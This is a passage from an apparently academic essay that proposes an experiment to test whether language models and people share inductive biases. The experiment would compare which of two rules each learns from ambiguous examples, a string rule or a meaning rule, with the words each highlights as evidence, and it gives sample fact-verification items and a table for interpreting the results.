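Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found more agreement when they repeated the word-order experiment on models. They removed every phrase with more than one modifier from a training corpus of 100 million tokens, and the models still preferred the human-like order in 70 to 76 percent of test items. But the models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", while people's is typically strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective, as in "these fluffy dogs". A single average would have hidden this difference.

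### An experiment that would join the two lines

None of these studies combines ambiguous training with human highlights. A study that did would show whether models that match people on which words count as evidence also tend to favor the same rules.

For example, a fact-verification item could use the evidence "The film, a comedy shot in 1993, came out in 1995, and its sequel came out in 1999." The string rule accepts a claim if every number in it appears in the evidence, and the meaning rule accepts a claim if the evidence supports it.

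| Claim | String rule | Meaning rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequel came out in 1999. | Accept | Accept | Training |
| The sequel came out in 2003. | Reject | Reject | Training |
| The sequel came out in 1995. | Accept | Reject | Testing |
| The film came out in the 1990s. | Reject | Accept | Testing |

For the claim that the sequel came out in 1995, someone using the string rule would mark "1995" in both texts, while someone using the meaning rule would also need to mark "sequel" and "1999". In the doctor and lawyer example, both rules depend on the same words. The experiment should include both kinds of item to measure how often highlights fail to reveal a difference in rules.

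Researchers would write about 20 such pairs of rules, some for entailment and some for fact verification, with perhaps 24 training examples each. People and models would see the same examples, labelled X or Y, with no description of the task. As in Wilson and Frank's experiment, people would practise until they got 90 percent right. The models would get the examples both in a prompt and through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 24 examples may be unstable, so researchers should also train another set of models on several thousand examples made from the same templates.

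The main models should have no earlier training on entailment or fact-checking labels, so they must come from developers who publish their training data. Researchers also shouldn't tune them on people's answers, because any match with people would then come from the tuning. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) did tune its models this way, to fit human learning data. Copies with random weights would help show how much of any preference comes from pretraining. Each model would need dozens of runs, and each pair of rules would need about 40 people, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on the share who adopt a rule.

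People would answer each test item without feedback, then mark the words that led to their answer. This differs from e-SNLI and SpanEx, where annotators justified a label they had been given. Researchers would likewise compute attribution scores for the label the model itself chose. Before that, they would test the attribution method on models trained with unambiguous data, to check that it distinguishes models that learned a string rule from models that learned a meaning rule.

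The baseline would replace each highlighted word with a random word of the same class from the same text. The evidence mentions 1993 to give the baseline another year to choose from. If a person marks one of the three years, a model that picks a year at random will match it a third of the time, so only agreement above that level counts. People might mark every content word in the pair about the doctor and the lawyer, so that pair would also need extra nouns and verbs.

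### What each result would mean

| Rule chosen on test items | Overlap with highlights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | Above the matched baseline | A shared preference between these rules, with similar evidence |
| Same as people's | At or below the baseline | A shared preference that the highlight comparison misses |
| Different from people's | Above the matched baseline | Agreement about words without a shared preference |
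| Different from people's | At or below the baseline | No shared preference, and the highlight comparison detects this |

The outcome in the third row would weaken the SpanEx conclusion most. If models often chose a different rule from people and still scored well against their highlights, a good score would be no evidence of a shared bias. If that combination were rare, comparing highlights would be an easy and fairly reliable substitute for the full experiment.

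If people split evenly between two rules, they have no common preference for a model to share. If people agree on one rule but a model's runs are divided between the two, the model's bias is weaker than theirs, even if its runs favor the same rule on average.

A single matching choice is weak evidence of a shared bias, since two learners choosing between two rules at random would agree half the time. Over 20 pairs of rules, they would agree on 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. But a model that always preferred the rule based on meaning would also match people often if people mostly preferred it too. A stronger test is whether the model prefers meaning most strongly on the same pairs as people do, and chooses the surface rule on the same pairs.

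Even that result would concern what adults and pretrained models bring to a new task, not where they got it. If the pretrained models matched people and the random-weight copies didn't, the pretrained models would have acquired the preference from human-written text. It would still be a shared inductive bias in the sense the SpanEx claim depends on, because it would determine which rule people and models learn when the new training data fit more than one.
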